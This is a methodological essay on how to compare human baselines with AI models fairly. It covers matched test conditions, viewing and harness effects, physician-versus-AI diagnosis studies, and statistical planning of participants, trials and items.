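| Memory aids | The model can write out its working, people must keep it in their heads | Model |
| Answer format | One side chooses from fewer options | The side with fewer options |
| Pay | People earn the same whether or not they try hard | Model |
| Attempts | One side gets more tries, or counts only its best one | The side with more tries |

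Ivanova (2024), in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, recommends testing people and models under the same conditions by default. If people need instructions to do well, the model should get them too, and if people do well without practice, a model at human level should do well without examples. Researchers who test them differently should justify the difference and point it out when they present the results.

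Test questions are hard to match for people and models because models have probably seen the best-known ones, such as one about a trophy that doesn't fit into a suitcase, many times in training. Ivanova warns that small changes, like replacing "trophy" with "prize", may not be enough to make the question new.

Identical wording doesn't guarantee an equal test. In MindGames, Moore and colleagues gave people and models the same instructions, apart from a section on formatting for the models. But people could learn from one game to the next, while models never saw an earlier game, which favoured people. The formatting section instructed the models to write a short plan before every message, which favoured the models. The software stopped people from sending messages of more than 300 characters but cut off the end of longer messages from models. In one published game, o1-preview lost parts of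 two questions that way. The dollar for each win presumably didn't motivate the models. The net effect of these differences is unknown.

### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

Someone who fails a logic test in a foreign language may still be logical. Psychologists who compare animals with people have the same problem. An animal may fail a task because it lacks the ability, misunderstands what the experimenter wants, or doesn't care about the reward. Linguists separate competence, what a speaker is able to do, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion.

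In 2021 and 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people were more reliable than language models at handling nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are new". The verb "holds" has to be singular to agree with "man", which sits between two plural nouns, "keys" and "cabinets". The models scored below chance on sentences with this pattern, which were the hardest type.

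Lampinen's *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024) compared the preparation that people and models had received before the test. The people had completed 40 training trials covering every type of sentence, and they got feedback after each trial, even during the test. The models had received only the beginning of a sentence.

Lampinen repeated the test with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model from 2022. Without any help, it too did worse than chance in two hard conditions. When he put two correct sentences of an easier type in front of each question, it made fewer errors than people in every condition. With eight sentences, its error rate stayed below 10% throughout. A model a tenth of the size also did better than people.

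A further experiment suggests that the two example sentences helped mostly by indicating that correct sentences were wanted, rather than by teaching grammar. Lampinen tried eight examples with no nesting at all, and Chinchilla still made far fewer errors than people on the hardest type. Chinchilla had learned to continue all kinds of internet text, including hurried forum posts and jokes with deliberately bad grammar, so without examples it wouldn't necessarily continue a sentence correctly. Lampinen compares testing a model without examples to shouting a question at a stranger on the street.

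He also re-examined the human data and found that people were not clearly better than chance the first time they saw the hardest sentences after training. They may have improved with repetition, but the trend was not quite significant (p = 0.063). The data came from only 55 people, who each saw the key sentence type five times.

The comparison is still uneven. The people read Italian and the models read English. The people also had to spot an error and could respond at any point up to the end of the sentence, while the model had to choose immediately between two verb forms. So the reanalysis gives stronger support to the idea that the test caused the original gap than to the idea that Chinchilla is better at grammar than people.

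Developers now train chat models to follow instructions, so this misunderstanding should be rarer. Examples don't fix every failure. In a later study that Lampinen discusses, examples helped models reason about which properties a category passes on to its members, but the benefit depended on the model and on whether a misleading shortcut was available.

The distinction is also easy to abuse, because anyone who favors models or people can blame their failures on the test conditions. One reasonable check is whether the help explains what the task is or gives away how to do it. Chinchilla's unnested examples only explained the task. The help that models received in MindGames is harder to classify.

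### Help that only the models received

Moore and colleagues wanted to know why models did badly in HIDDEN, the condition in which the persuader has to ask what the target knows and likes. They ran four variants of it, on models only, with 20 games each:

- A rewritten story presented the target as an automated system and avoided words such as "think" and "believe".
- A hint told the persuader that it might ask about the target's preferences and knowledge, and gave examples of such questions.
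- A model game, placed before the real one, showed a persuader asking the right questions and then disclosing only the two facts needed.
- A fixed menu replaced free conversation. On each turn the persuader chose from a list of moves: ask what the target likes, ask what it knows, ask how it ranks the proposals, or disclose a fact.

The hint made o1-preview ask more questions but didn't help it win. Its success rate rose from about 20% to 60% when it could see the model game, and to 80% with the menu, about the same as when the game showed it the target's mind from the start. DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the menu. The models without extended reasoning didn't win more in any variant, even when they asked about everything in every game.

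The 60% win rate is 12 wins in 20 games, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 78%, and the 80% is 16 wins in 20, with an interval of 58% to 92%. Both aids probably helped a lot, but 20 games are too few to tell which helped more. The menu also changed several things at once. It showed the model which moves existed, returned the answers in a tidy format, and removed the need for GPT-4o to interpret the messages, which also removed any mistakes GPT-4o had made in sorting them.

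o1-preview could clearly use the target's answers once it had them, as its results in REVEALED had already suggested, but it rarely asked for them. Moore and colleagues argue that asking the right questions is the essential part of the ability, since it requires the persuader to realise that the other player has a mind with its own contents. On that view, the menu and the model game supply what the test is meant to measure. The opposing view is that a demonstration only explains an unfamiliar game, as a practice round would. The model game did both, since it showed the rules in action and a complete winning strategy. The variants therefore show where o1-preview failed, but not that it had an unused capacity for theory of mind.

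People never got any of this help, so half of the comparison is missing:

| | Standard HIDDEN game | After seeing a model game |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | not tested |
| o1-preview | 18% | 60% (20 games) |

The 60% and 29% scores can't establish whether o1-preview outperforms people once it understands the game, because the people weren't shown a demonstration. A demonstration might have helped them just as much, especially those who scored zero because they had misread the instructions. It might also have done little, since people did no better in REVEALED, where they had all the answers from the start. Many seem to have had trouble both obtaining the information and using it. Moore and colleagues note that the variants could be run on people, and the model game would be the most informative.

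### Four ways of looking at the same pictures

A seemingly minor test condition can decide whether people or models score higher. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *HumanVQA* for visual question answering, where a person or model answers a question about an image. They took 96 items from each of ten existing tests, 960 in all, and reduced each to a choice between the correct answer and one wrong answer.

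A hundred people recruited through Prolific and 20 in a laboratory answered 240 items each. Another 33 people answered 192 items each, with the original two to five options. Together the 153 participants completed 35,136 trials. The researchers varied how long the image stayed on the screen and whether people read the question before the image as well as after it. The accuracies below come from the hundred online participants.

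| Viewing condition | Image on screen | Question shown before the image | Human accuracy | Models that beat people (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | No | 66.9% | 13 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | Yes | 68.7% | – |
| Free viewing | As long as the person wants | No | 75.8% | – |
| Guided search | As long as the person wants | Yes | 81.0% | 6 |

Seven models did better or worse than people depending on how long the people could look and whether they knew what to look for. Kang and colleagues checked 101 benchmark papers, and only one stated a time limit for its human participants.

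Having more time to look mattered more than seeing the question first. Letting people look for as long as they liked added 8.8 points. Showing them the question first added another 5.2 points when their time was unlimited, but only 1.8 when it was limited. The difference between the worst and best conditions was 14 points overall and 24 on RealWorldQA, one of the ten tests.

The 14 points also understate the change, because people who guess between two options are right half the time. If people know the answer to a share *k* of the items and guess the rest, their accuracy is

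$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2a - 1.$$

By this rough measure they knew 34% of the answers after a glimpse and 62% under guided search.

The same correction helps explain the effect of answer format. On the 192 items that people answered in both formats, accuracy under guided search was 73.6% with two options and 57.8% with the original ones, where guessing succeeds about a quarter of the time. Corrected for guessing, these become 47% and 44%. People seem to have known about as much in either format, and most of the 16-point drop came from fewer lucky guesses. If a study gave people two options and models four, the extra lucky guesses would unfairly raise people's scores relative to the models' scores.

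Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard human baseline because it is closest to how most models take such tests. This suits the 14 models that process the question and image together, but the other six convert the image into numbers before they receive the question, which is more like free viewing. Those six scored between 57% and 64%, lower than people in every condition, so the choice of baseline doesn't affect whether people outperformed them.

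People can do better than they did in guided search. Participants could look for as long as they wanted, but typically moved on after two or three seconds, and they couldn't zoom in. On V\*, which tests finding small details in large images, they scored 60.6%, while the test's published human score is 98.95%. The two figures come from different sets of items, but the published study used the original answer options, which should have made its test harder. Not being able to zoom in plausibly explains much of the gap, and would also explain why strong models often beat people on items of this kind.

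Researchers can't avoid the problem by asking models to imitate restricted viewing. When Kang and colleagues told 12 models to answer as a person would under each viewing condition, such as after a glimpse, each model's accuracy varied by at most 3 points. Reducing the detail in the image worked better. It lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 88% to 76%.

### What a model remembers between moves

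For a model that plays a long game, the harness does much of what viewing conditions do for people. In ARC Prize's tests of Astra in September 2026, the Standard harness kept only the model's notes, while the other harness, called the Provider Adapter, kept its hidden reasoning too and condensed long conversations. The effect depended on how much reasoning effort the researchers allowed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
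|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of effort hardly affected the score with the Provider Adapter, but it changed the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, where higher effort didn't always help. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run. Astra could probably work out the games under the Standard harness, but it seems to have kept losing its earlier reasoning and having to rebuild it from its notes.

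The Provider Adapter seems the fairer harness for comparing models with people. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A person tested under the Standard harness's conditions would forget everything between moves except what they had written on a notepad. The Provider Adapter still gives models some advantage, because a stored record of reasoning is more reliable than human memory. Astra's lead over people in the number of actions comes from this harness.

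ARC Prize has good reason to keep the Standard harness as well, because it gives models from every developer the same interface, which makes them easier to compare with one another. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. It now reports both scores. In a third harness, Astra could run code and built its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize treats that harness as a test of the model together with its tools, because the human testers had nothing similar.

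The way testers were paid may have given Astra a small advantage. They earned $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. The benchmark scores the number of actions, but the bonus depended only on finishing, so testers had little financial reason to limit their moves.

### Physicians without their usual resources

The dispute over matching was especially sharp in medicine. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. The player reads a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests, and a language model with access to the case file supplies the findings. Microsoft's system, running on o3, diagnosed up to 85.5% of the cases correctly. Twenty-one physicians averaged 19.9%, and the best reached 41%.

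The physicians read the same opening as the models, questioned the same program, and could take as long and order as many tests as they liked. But Microsoft did not let them use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, because the original cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. Some search engines also now add AI-written summaries, which was Microsoft's other reason for the ban.

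Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study had removed textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues, which they consider core resources of modern medicine. They also thought that 21 generalists were too few for broad conclusions and that the cases were too unusual to represent clinical practice. Both sides were given the same cases, so using unusual ones doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it does limit what the results show about everyday medicine.

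Microsoft had anticipated much of this. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, acknowledged that physicians might normally consult colleagues, textbooks and even AI, but said they had excluded these "to enable a fair comparison to raw human performance". Nori and colleagues call their human result a first approximation. They also ask whether such systems should be compared with one physician or with a whole hospital team, since a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist.

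An earlier Google study, *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023), gives some idea of how much the ban mattered. Twenty physicians read case reports from the same journal and listed up to ten possible diagnoses for each, first unaided and then with help.

| Who made the list | Lists that include the right diagnosis |
|---|---|
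| Physicians, unaided | 33.6% |
| Physicians, with search and other usual resources | 44.5% |
| Physicians, with Google's model (and search if they wanted) | 51.8% |
| Google's model alone | 59.1% |

The usual resources cut the physicians' deficit from about 25 points to 15. The true benefit was probably somewhat smaller, because the table's unaided figure covers all the physicians, and those assigned to search had done better than the others even before they searched. The search group's gain was closer to 8 points.

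The two studies set different tasks, so we can't assume the figure carries over. But if resources had added 8 to 11 points in the Microsoft study, the physicians would have averaged around 30%, still far below the AI system. The critics are right that the ban made the gap look larger, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gap. A team with the right specialists might have done much better than 30%, but the study didn't test one.

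The AI side also had advantages. Each physician worked alone, while Microsoft's system makes one model play a panel of five doctors, and the 85.5% version combines the work of several such panels. This setup accounts for only a small part of the score, because o3 with a simple prompt already reached 78.6%.

*A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) has a similar imbalance. It compared nine clinicians with an AI system on 110 cases of rare disease. All the clinicians worked "under identical conditions" from the same patient records, without references or tools. The AI system received the same records, but it included a component for retrieving medical knowledge.

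### Identical conditions, or each side at its normal best

These disputes reflect two ideas of a fair test. Ivanova, like King and Nori, holds that both sides should work under the same conditions, because otherwise nobody can tell what caused a difference in performance. The objections of Carvalho and colleagues fit a second idea, that each side should work as it normally does at its best, because patients and employers have to choose between real doctors and real systems.

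Identical conditions are better for finding what causes a difference in scores, but they can still favor one side. In a closed-book exam, a model can use much of what it learned from a large amount of medical text, while a physician who has spent twelve years learning where to look things up can't use a good part of their skill.

"Normal best" is a difficult standard to apply because someone has to decide what it is. Developers may try many prompts and harnesses before they report a score, while human participants usually get one study design and one attempt. Lampinen suggests matching the effort, so if researchers refined the human instructions through pilot studies, they may need to refine the model's prompt too. A physician's normal best may also now include using AI, in which case the comparison is between a model and people who use one. In the Google study, physicians with access to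 the model did better than those without it, but worse than the model alone.

The test conditions should depend on the claim. To compare ability, people and models should get the same explanation of the task and no help with the part being tested. If the claim is about who should do a job, both should have the tools used in that job. The Microsoft study is hard to interpret partly because it mixes the two approaches. Its physicians worked under restrictions, while its AI system was tuned for the task.

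The best solution is often to test people both ways, as McDuff and colleagues did when they had each physician diagnose a case unaided and then again with help. This requires no extra participants, but the physicians who searched also spent another seven minutes on each case, and some of their improvement may have come from the extra time to think. Researchers could estimate how much by having another group reconsider each case without any resources.

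## Choosing how many people, how many trials each and how many items

The 202 HIDDEN trials in MindGames came from about 63 people, who played an average of 3.2 games each, so the trials were not independent. This estimate assumes that nobody played in both conditions, which is probably right, since Moore and colleagues had to rerun REVEALED later because of an error. Someone who misread the instructions and lost the first game was likely to lose the next two as well, and those two losses added little new evidence.

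If each person had either always won or always lost, one game each would have been enough, and the 202 trials would have given only as much information as 63 independent trials. If everyone had had the same chance of winning, who played which game wouldn't have mattered, and all 202 trials would have counted as independent. Real experiments fall in between, so researchers need a rough idea of where theirs will fall before deciding how many people to recruit and how many trials to ask of each.

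### What repeated trials are worth

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is the share of the variation in trial outcomes that comes from stable differences between participants. When a trial can only succeed or fail, its variance is μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average success rate. Part of this is the variance of people's personal success rates around μ, which we can call σ_b² (*b* for "between people"). The rest, σ_w², is variation within each person's own trials. Then

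$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

A split group pushes ρ up. In the invented MindGames group, 36% of people win 80% of their games and the rest never win, so μ is 0.288. The good players are 0.512 above this average and the others are 0.288 below it, which gives

$$\sigma_b^2 = 0.36 \times 0.512^2 + 0.64 \times 0.288^2 = 0.147, \qquad \rho = \frac{0.147}{0.288 \times 0.712} = 0.72.$$

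The next step is to find what ρ does to the uncertainty of an average. Medical statisticians solved this problem for trials that assign whole groups of patients, such as everyone at one practice, to a treatment. *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation* (1998), a short note in the BMJ, gives the variance of a group's average as the variance between groups plus the variance within groups divided by the group's size. With a person in place of the group and *m* trials in place of the patients, the variance of one person's average is

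$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}.$$

If σ² is the total variance of a trial, then σ_b² is ρσ² and σ_w² is (1 − ρ)σ². Substituting these, and dividing by *n* because we average over *n* people, gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{m}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

With *nm* independent trials, the variance would be σ²/(*nm*). Using the same people repeatedly multiplies this variance by the factor in square brackets, called the *design effect*. Leslie Kish coined the term in 1965, according to the UN Statistics Division. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective number of trials.

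For 202 trials at 3.2 per person, a ρ of 0.3 gives a design effect of 1 + 2.2 × 0.3 = 1.66 and about 122 effective trials. A ρ of 0.5 gives 2.1 and about 96. Four groups with the same 29% mean, from everyone being alike to a complete split, have very different values of ρ:

| Make-up of the group (mean 29% in every case) | ρ | Effective trials out of 202 | 95% margin of error on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
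| Everyone wins 29% of the time | 0 | 202 | ±6 points |
| Half win 58% of the time, half never win | 0.41 | 106 | ±9 points |
| 36% win 80% of the time, 64% never win | 0.72 | 78 | ±10 points |
| 29% always win, 71% never win | 1 | 63 | ±11 points |

The bottom row agrees with PlasmoGenEpi's online statistics tutorial *The Design Effect*, which gives the effective sample size at ρ = 1 as the number of clusters (here, people). A researcher who treats the trials as independent will report the ±6 in the top row, whichever group the data came from.

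The calculation slightly overstates the effective sample size of MindGames, because some people played all five games and others only one or two. People who played more have more weight in the overall average, so *m* in the formula should be the mean number of trials per person plus the variance divided by the mean. If the number of games per person had a standard deviation of 1.5, *m* would rise from 3.2 to 3.9, and at ρ = 0.5 the 202 trials would be equivalent to about 82 independent trials instead of 96.

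Values of ρ from medical research are far too low to use here, because two patients of the same practice have much less in common than two attempts by the same person. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation from primary care research* (2004) collected 1,039 estimates from 31 studies and found a median of 0.01, with a range from 0 to 0.84. For a new task, a pilot with 20 or 30 people will give a rough estimate of ρ. If some people may never succeed, 0.5 seems a sensible guess.

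### When the items are a sample too

A human baseline depends on the puzzles as well as the people. If a test's ten puzzles happen to be easy, everybody's score will be higher, and recruiting another thousand people won't correct that. Researchers who want to generalise to other puzzles of the same kind have to treat the puzzles as a sample, just as they do the participants.

Herbert Clark made this argument in 1973 about psychologists who routinely drew conclusions about language from experiments on a handful of nouns or verbs. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to check how often the usual tests found an effect that didn't exist. Tests that accounted for the sampling of only people or only items could, in extreme cases, produce false alarms at least ten times as often as intended, which at the customary 5% rate means in at least half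 of experiments where there is no effect.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2016), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, work out the variances for many designs, extending a paper that the three published in 2014 on designs in which every person responds to every item. For a plain average, the same approach leads to a simple formula. Suppose *n* people each attempt *m* of *q* items, spread evenly. The variance of the mean is then approximately

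$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{q} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{nm}.$$

Here σ_P² is the variance from some people being better than others, and σ_I² is the variance from some items being easier than others. The third term, σ_C², is the variance from particular people finding particular items unusually easy or hard, plus chance. For example, a cook might do unusually well on the MindGames story about a school canteen.

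Adding people shrinks the people and combination terms, and adding items shrinks the item term. Adding trials per person shrinks only the combination term, unless the extra trials use new items. The table below assumes an average success rate of 50%, with 20% of the variance due to people, 20% to items and 60% to the combination. Variances are in squared percentage points.

| Design | Trials | People term | Item term | Combination term | 95% margin |
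|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people, the same 10 items each | 300 | 16.7 | 50 | 5 | ±17 points |
| 60 people, the same 10 items each | 600 | 8.3 | 50 | 2.5 | ±15 points |
| 30 people, the same 20 items each | 600 | 16.7 | 25 | 2.5 | ±13 points |
| 30 people, 10 items each out of 100 | 300 | 16.7 | 5 | 5 | ±10 points |
| 60 people, 10 items each out of 100 | 600 | 8.3 | 5 | 2.5 | ±8 points |

Doubling the number of people who see the same ten items barely narrows the margin. Even with infinitely many people, the item term would keep it at ±14 points. Giving the original 30 people different selections from a pool of 100 items cuts the margin from ±17 points to ±10 without taking more of their time.

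Judd and colleagues describe the same ceiling for statistical power, the chance that an experiment detects a real effect of a given size. If the number of items is fixed, adding people raises power only up to a limit, which can be far below 100%. They think many researchers don't know this, and cite a review of one field where the average study had 80 participants and only 12 items. If people and items vary about equally, adding to the smaller sample raises power most. With 300 people and 10 items, for example, adding ten items helps far more than adding ten people.

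The most efficient design gives every person a fresh set of items. This was one of Clark's suggestions, and R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* confirms that ordinary tests then give correct results. But 30 people with 15 trials each would need 450 items. If that is too many, Judd and colleagues suggest splitting the people into, say, three groups of ten and giving each group its own 15 items, for 45 in all.

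MindGames used a good range of effects, preferences and missing facts, but only five cover stories. Moore and colleagues drew 100 sets of these details at random from 10,000 that a program had generated, and gave each person a different set in every game. The results followed the same pattern in all five stories, which is reassuring, but five is still a small sample of the policy questions that people might argue about.

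The item term matters less in two situations. The first is when a claim covers only a fixed list of items, such as "people average 66% on these 120 puzzles", because there is no larger supply to generalise to. The second is when the model attempts the same items as the people, because an easy item then raises both scores and most of its effect drops out of the difference. Variance from items that suit people better than models, or the reverse, still remains and can be large, so using the same items for both does not justify using only ten.

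*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that a replication use new people and a new, often larger, sample of items. If a second group does well on the original ten puzzles, this shows that the first group's result wasn't luck, but not that people would do as well on other puzzles.

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) studied how many people should rate each item for judgements such as whether a comment is toxic, using a simulator built on several large sets of human ratings. Benchmark builders commonly collect one to five ratings per item, but this was often too few, and reliable results frequently required more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if they were divided well between items and raters. Adding items was better for comparing a model with the majority opinion, while adding raters per item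 was better for capturing the range of opinion.

The advice for toxicity ratings probably applies broadly to puzzles with a right answer, though the tasks differ. Estimating an average over all items requires many items but only a few people on each. Calculating a panel score, or saying how hard a particular item is, requires many people on that item.

### A planning table

Suppose researchers want to estimate the average human success rate to within ±*E*, with 95% confidence. If they have enough items for the item term to be negligible, the number of people they need is

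$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,\mu(1-\mu)}{E^2} \cdot \frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}.$$

The table uses μ = 50%, where the variance is greatest, so it is on the safe side for other averages.

| Margin of error | Trials per person | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 1 | 97 people | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| ±10 points | 3 | 39 | 52 | 65 | 77 |
| ±10 points | 5 | 27 | 43 | 58 | 73 |
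| ±10 points | 10 | 19 | 36 | 53 | 71 |
| ±10 points | 20 | 14 | 33 | 51 | 69 |
| ±5 points | 1 | 385 | 385 | 385 | 385 |
| ±5 points | 5 | 108 | 170 | 231 | 292 |
| ±5 points | 20 | 56 | 129 | 202 | 275 |

The smallest numbers in the table are a little optimistic, because with fewer than about 30 people the 1.96 should be somewhat larger.

If ρ is 0.5, asking each person for five trials instead of one reduces the number of people needed from 97 to 58. Another 15 trials each would reduce it only to 51, and no number of trials would bring it below 49. If ρ is 0.1, extra trials remain worthwhile for longer.

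The best number of trials per person also depends on what people cost. If recruiting and instructing someone costs as much as *c* trials, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is

$$m = \sqrt{c \cdot \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

trials each. When the instructions take as long as four games, this comes to two games at ρ = 0.5 and six at ρ = 0.1. That is the cheapest design for estimating an average, but two or three games per person are too few to tell whether people fall into two groups, so researchers who suspect a split should ask for more.

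Comparing people with a model requires more data than estimating the human average, because the model's score is uncertain too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error of the difference has to be about 1/2.8 of that difference. For a 10-point difference, this is 3.6 points. A model that succeeds on half of 200 independent trials has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the human average could add almost no error, which would take nearly 10,000 effective human trials. With 1,000 model trials, the researchers would need only 244 effective human trials, or 147 people with five trials each at ρ = 0.5. For a 20-point difference, the same design would need 31 people. Model trials usually cost less than human trials, so it makes sense to run more than 200 of them even if the human experiment stopped there.

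*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up that tested o3, used 200 games per condition to match the earlier human data. The sample size was also meant to detect large differences between conditions, not small departures from chance. It was more than enough to separate 65% from 6%, but too small to settle whether 6% was truly below the 10% chance baseline (p = 0.078).

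Researchers also need to recruit enough people to allow for lost data. When Moore and colleagues replaced the program with human targets in a role-playing version, they aimed for 100 trials in each of four conditions and collected 413. They excluded 47 unfinished games and another 182 in which the target did not initially favour the proposal that best fitted their assigned preferences, which suggests that the target had misunderstood the role. That left 184 trials, between 35 and 62 per condition. At that rate of loss, 100 usable trials per condition would have required about 900 in total. People had also signed up for five games each but completed 2.7 on average, because of dropouts and trouble matching players. A small pilot would probably have revealed both problems.

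### Ten people or fewer

The margin-of-error formula is unreliable for very small groups. If none of ten people solves a puzzle, it gives 0% ± 0, even though ten failures can't prove that nobody could solve it.

An exact interval avoids this by asking which true shares are compatible with the result. For three successes among ten people, the lower limit is the share at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the share at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. These limits are 7% and 65%. For no successes, the upper limit is the share *s* that solves

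$$(1-s)^{10} = 0.025, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = 1 - 0.025^{1/10} = 31\%.$$

So a puzzle that defeats ten people out of ten may still be one that almost a third of people can solve.

| People tested | True share if nobody succeeds | True share if 30% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–31% | 7–65% |
| 20 | 0–17% | 12–54% |
| 30 | 0–12% | 15–49% |
| 100 | 0–4% | 21–40% |

Many human baselines use panels of this size, at least for individual items. The minimum for an ARC-AGI-3 game is two finishers among about ten people, which is compatible with a true finishing rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. In ARCANA, one of six students solved the puzzle about Kepler's second law, which is compatible with a true solving rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%. Such results can show that an item is solvable, but they are a poor basis for ranking items by difficulty.

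Each person counts once in the interval formula, so ten people with five attempts each give a sample size of 10. Entering all 50 trials instead would make the interval much too narrow.

### The case for few people and many trials

Some psychologists think that this concern with the number of participants is often misplaced. *Small is beautiful* (Smith and Little, 2018) defends experiments in which a few people each complete hundreds or thousands of trials. Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting in the nineteenth century by testing only himself, and it still holds. Vision studies still often report only two or three observers, and Smith and Little see no sign that vision research has had more trouble than other fields reproducing its results.

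One argument for testing a few people with many trials each is that when each person supplies enough data for a conclusion about that person alone, every additional participant repeats the whole experiment. If ten out of twelve people then show the same effect, that is strong evidence that the effect is real and fairly general. An average over hundreds of people with a few trials each doesn't show whether everyone has a small effect or some people have a large one and others none.

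A simulation of response times illustrates this. Some of the simulated people had an effect and others lacked it, and each completed 400 trials in each of four conditions. With four people, testing them one at a time detected the effect in those who had it more than 90% of the time. A standard test of the group average did as well only when all four had the effect. If even one lacked it, the test's power fell to about 30%. The group test needed much larger groups to make up for this, and it still couldn't show that people differed.

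This argument is strong for a split group like the one in MindGames. Having twelve people play 50 games each would show who can play and how well, which having 63 people play three games each does not. It would also locate the upper peak.

But a human baseline is usually meant to describe a population, and Smith and Little say that estimating population values requires more participants. If all four people in a study succeed, the exact confidence interval for the share of people who can succeed runs from 40% to 100%. Smith and Little make two further exceptions, for tasks that change people as they do them and for tasks where each person can supply only limited data. MindGames meets both conditions. People may learn the trick after one game, so their fiftieth game would measure a practised player, and its five stories are too few for 50 games.

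*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested people on a game with four buttons. Three of the buttons light up red half the time, and the fourth lights up red 90% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in each round, and then has to say which button is the 90% one. Fifty people took part in a one-hour live competition, and 46 of them completed all 100 games, for a total of 4,600.

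The 46 people won about 61% of their games on average, where guessing would win 25%. Individual scores ran from about 37% to 77%, with most between 55% and 67%. With 100 games each, luck alone moves a person's score by about 5 points either way (one standard deviation). If all 46 had been equally good, their scores would typically have run from about 50% to 72%, so the person who scored 37% was almost certainly worse than average at the game.

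Guiomar and colleagues calculated that perfect play wins 67.8% of games on average, because the buttons are sometimes misleading. Nobody's true success rate can be higher than that, so the top score of 77% must include at least 9 points of luck. The best performer's score is therefore unreliable even with 100 trials per person.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2023) found a similar spread in *Seeing is not always believing*, where 50 people each judged whether 100 images were photographs or AI-generated. The average score was 61.3%, and scores ranged from 40% to 73%. Among 50 equally skilled people, luck alone would produce a top score of about 72% on average, so the 73% is not evidence that anyone in the group was especially good at the task.

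The human average in the button game is also less precise than 4,600 trials might suggest. Judging from the published range, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 8 points. Removing the part due to luck leaves a standard deviation of about 6 points in people's true rates, which makes ρ roughly 0.017. Even with ρ this small, 100 trials each give a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.017 = 2.7, so the 4,600 games provide only as much precision as about 1,700 independent ones. The margin of error is ±2.3 points instead of ±1.4. With unlimited games per person it would still be about ±1.8, and only more people could reduce it further.

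Even that margin applies only to people like the participants, who were willing to come to a competition and play for an hour. A more precise average would not make this unusual group more representative of other people.

### What counts as one on the model's side

Researchers who run a model 200 times have, in effect, done a small-*N* study with a single participant. They learn a lot about that model and nothing certain about any other. In MindGames, the 200 games that o1-preview played in each condition are evidence about the version that OpenAI dated September 12, 2024, with the prompt that Moore and colleagues used, not about "language models" or even "reasoning models" in general. A claim about a whole class of models needs several members of the class, and two sizes of Llama 3.1 from the same developer provide less evidence for it than two unrelated models would.

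The unit of comparison also includes the model's settings, so a score for "GPT-5" is incomplete without them. In the study by Guiomar and colleagues, eight models played at both low and high reasoning effort, and high effort raised their success by about 14 points on average. Each combination of model and setting played at least 1,400 games, which gives a margin of about ±2.6 points, close to the margin for the human players.

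Repeating an item helps even less with some models than with people. Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o and the Llama models at a temperature of zero, which makes a model pick its most likely next word every time, so asking the same question again produces nearly the same answer. The 200 trials were informative because they used 200 different games, 40 for each story. The number of distinct items therefore limits precision here.

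A further problem arises when the claim is about a way of building models, for example that a certain size or mixture of training data produces a certain ability. Training starts from random numbers determined by a seed, and the same recipe with a different seed produces a different model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on addition with hundreds of seeds each. The models practised on numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results were bimodal, with some runs learning a method that worked on longer numbers and others failing to, although only the seed differed.

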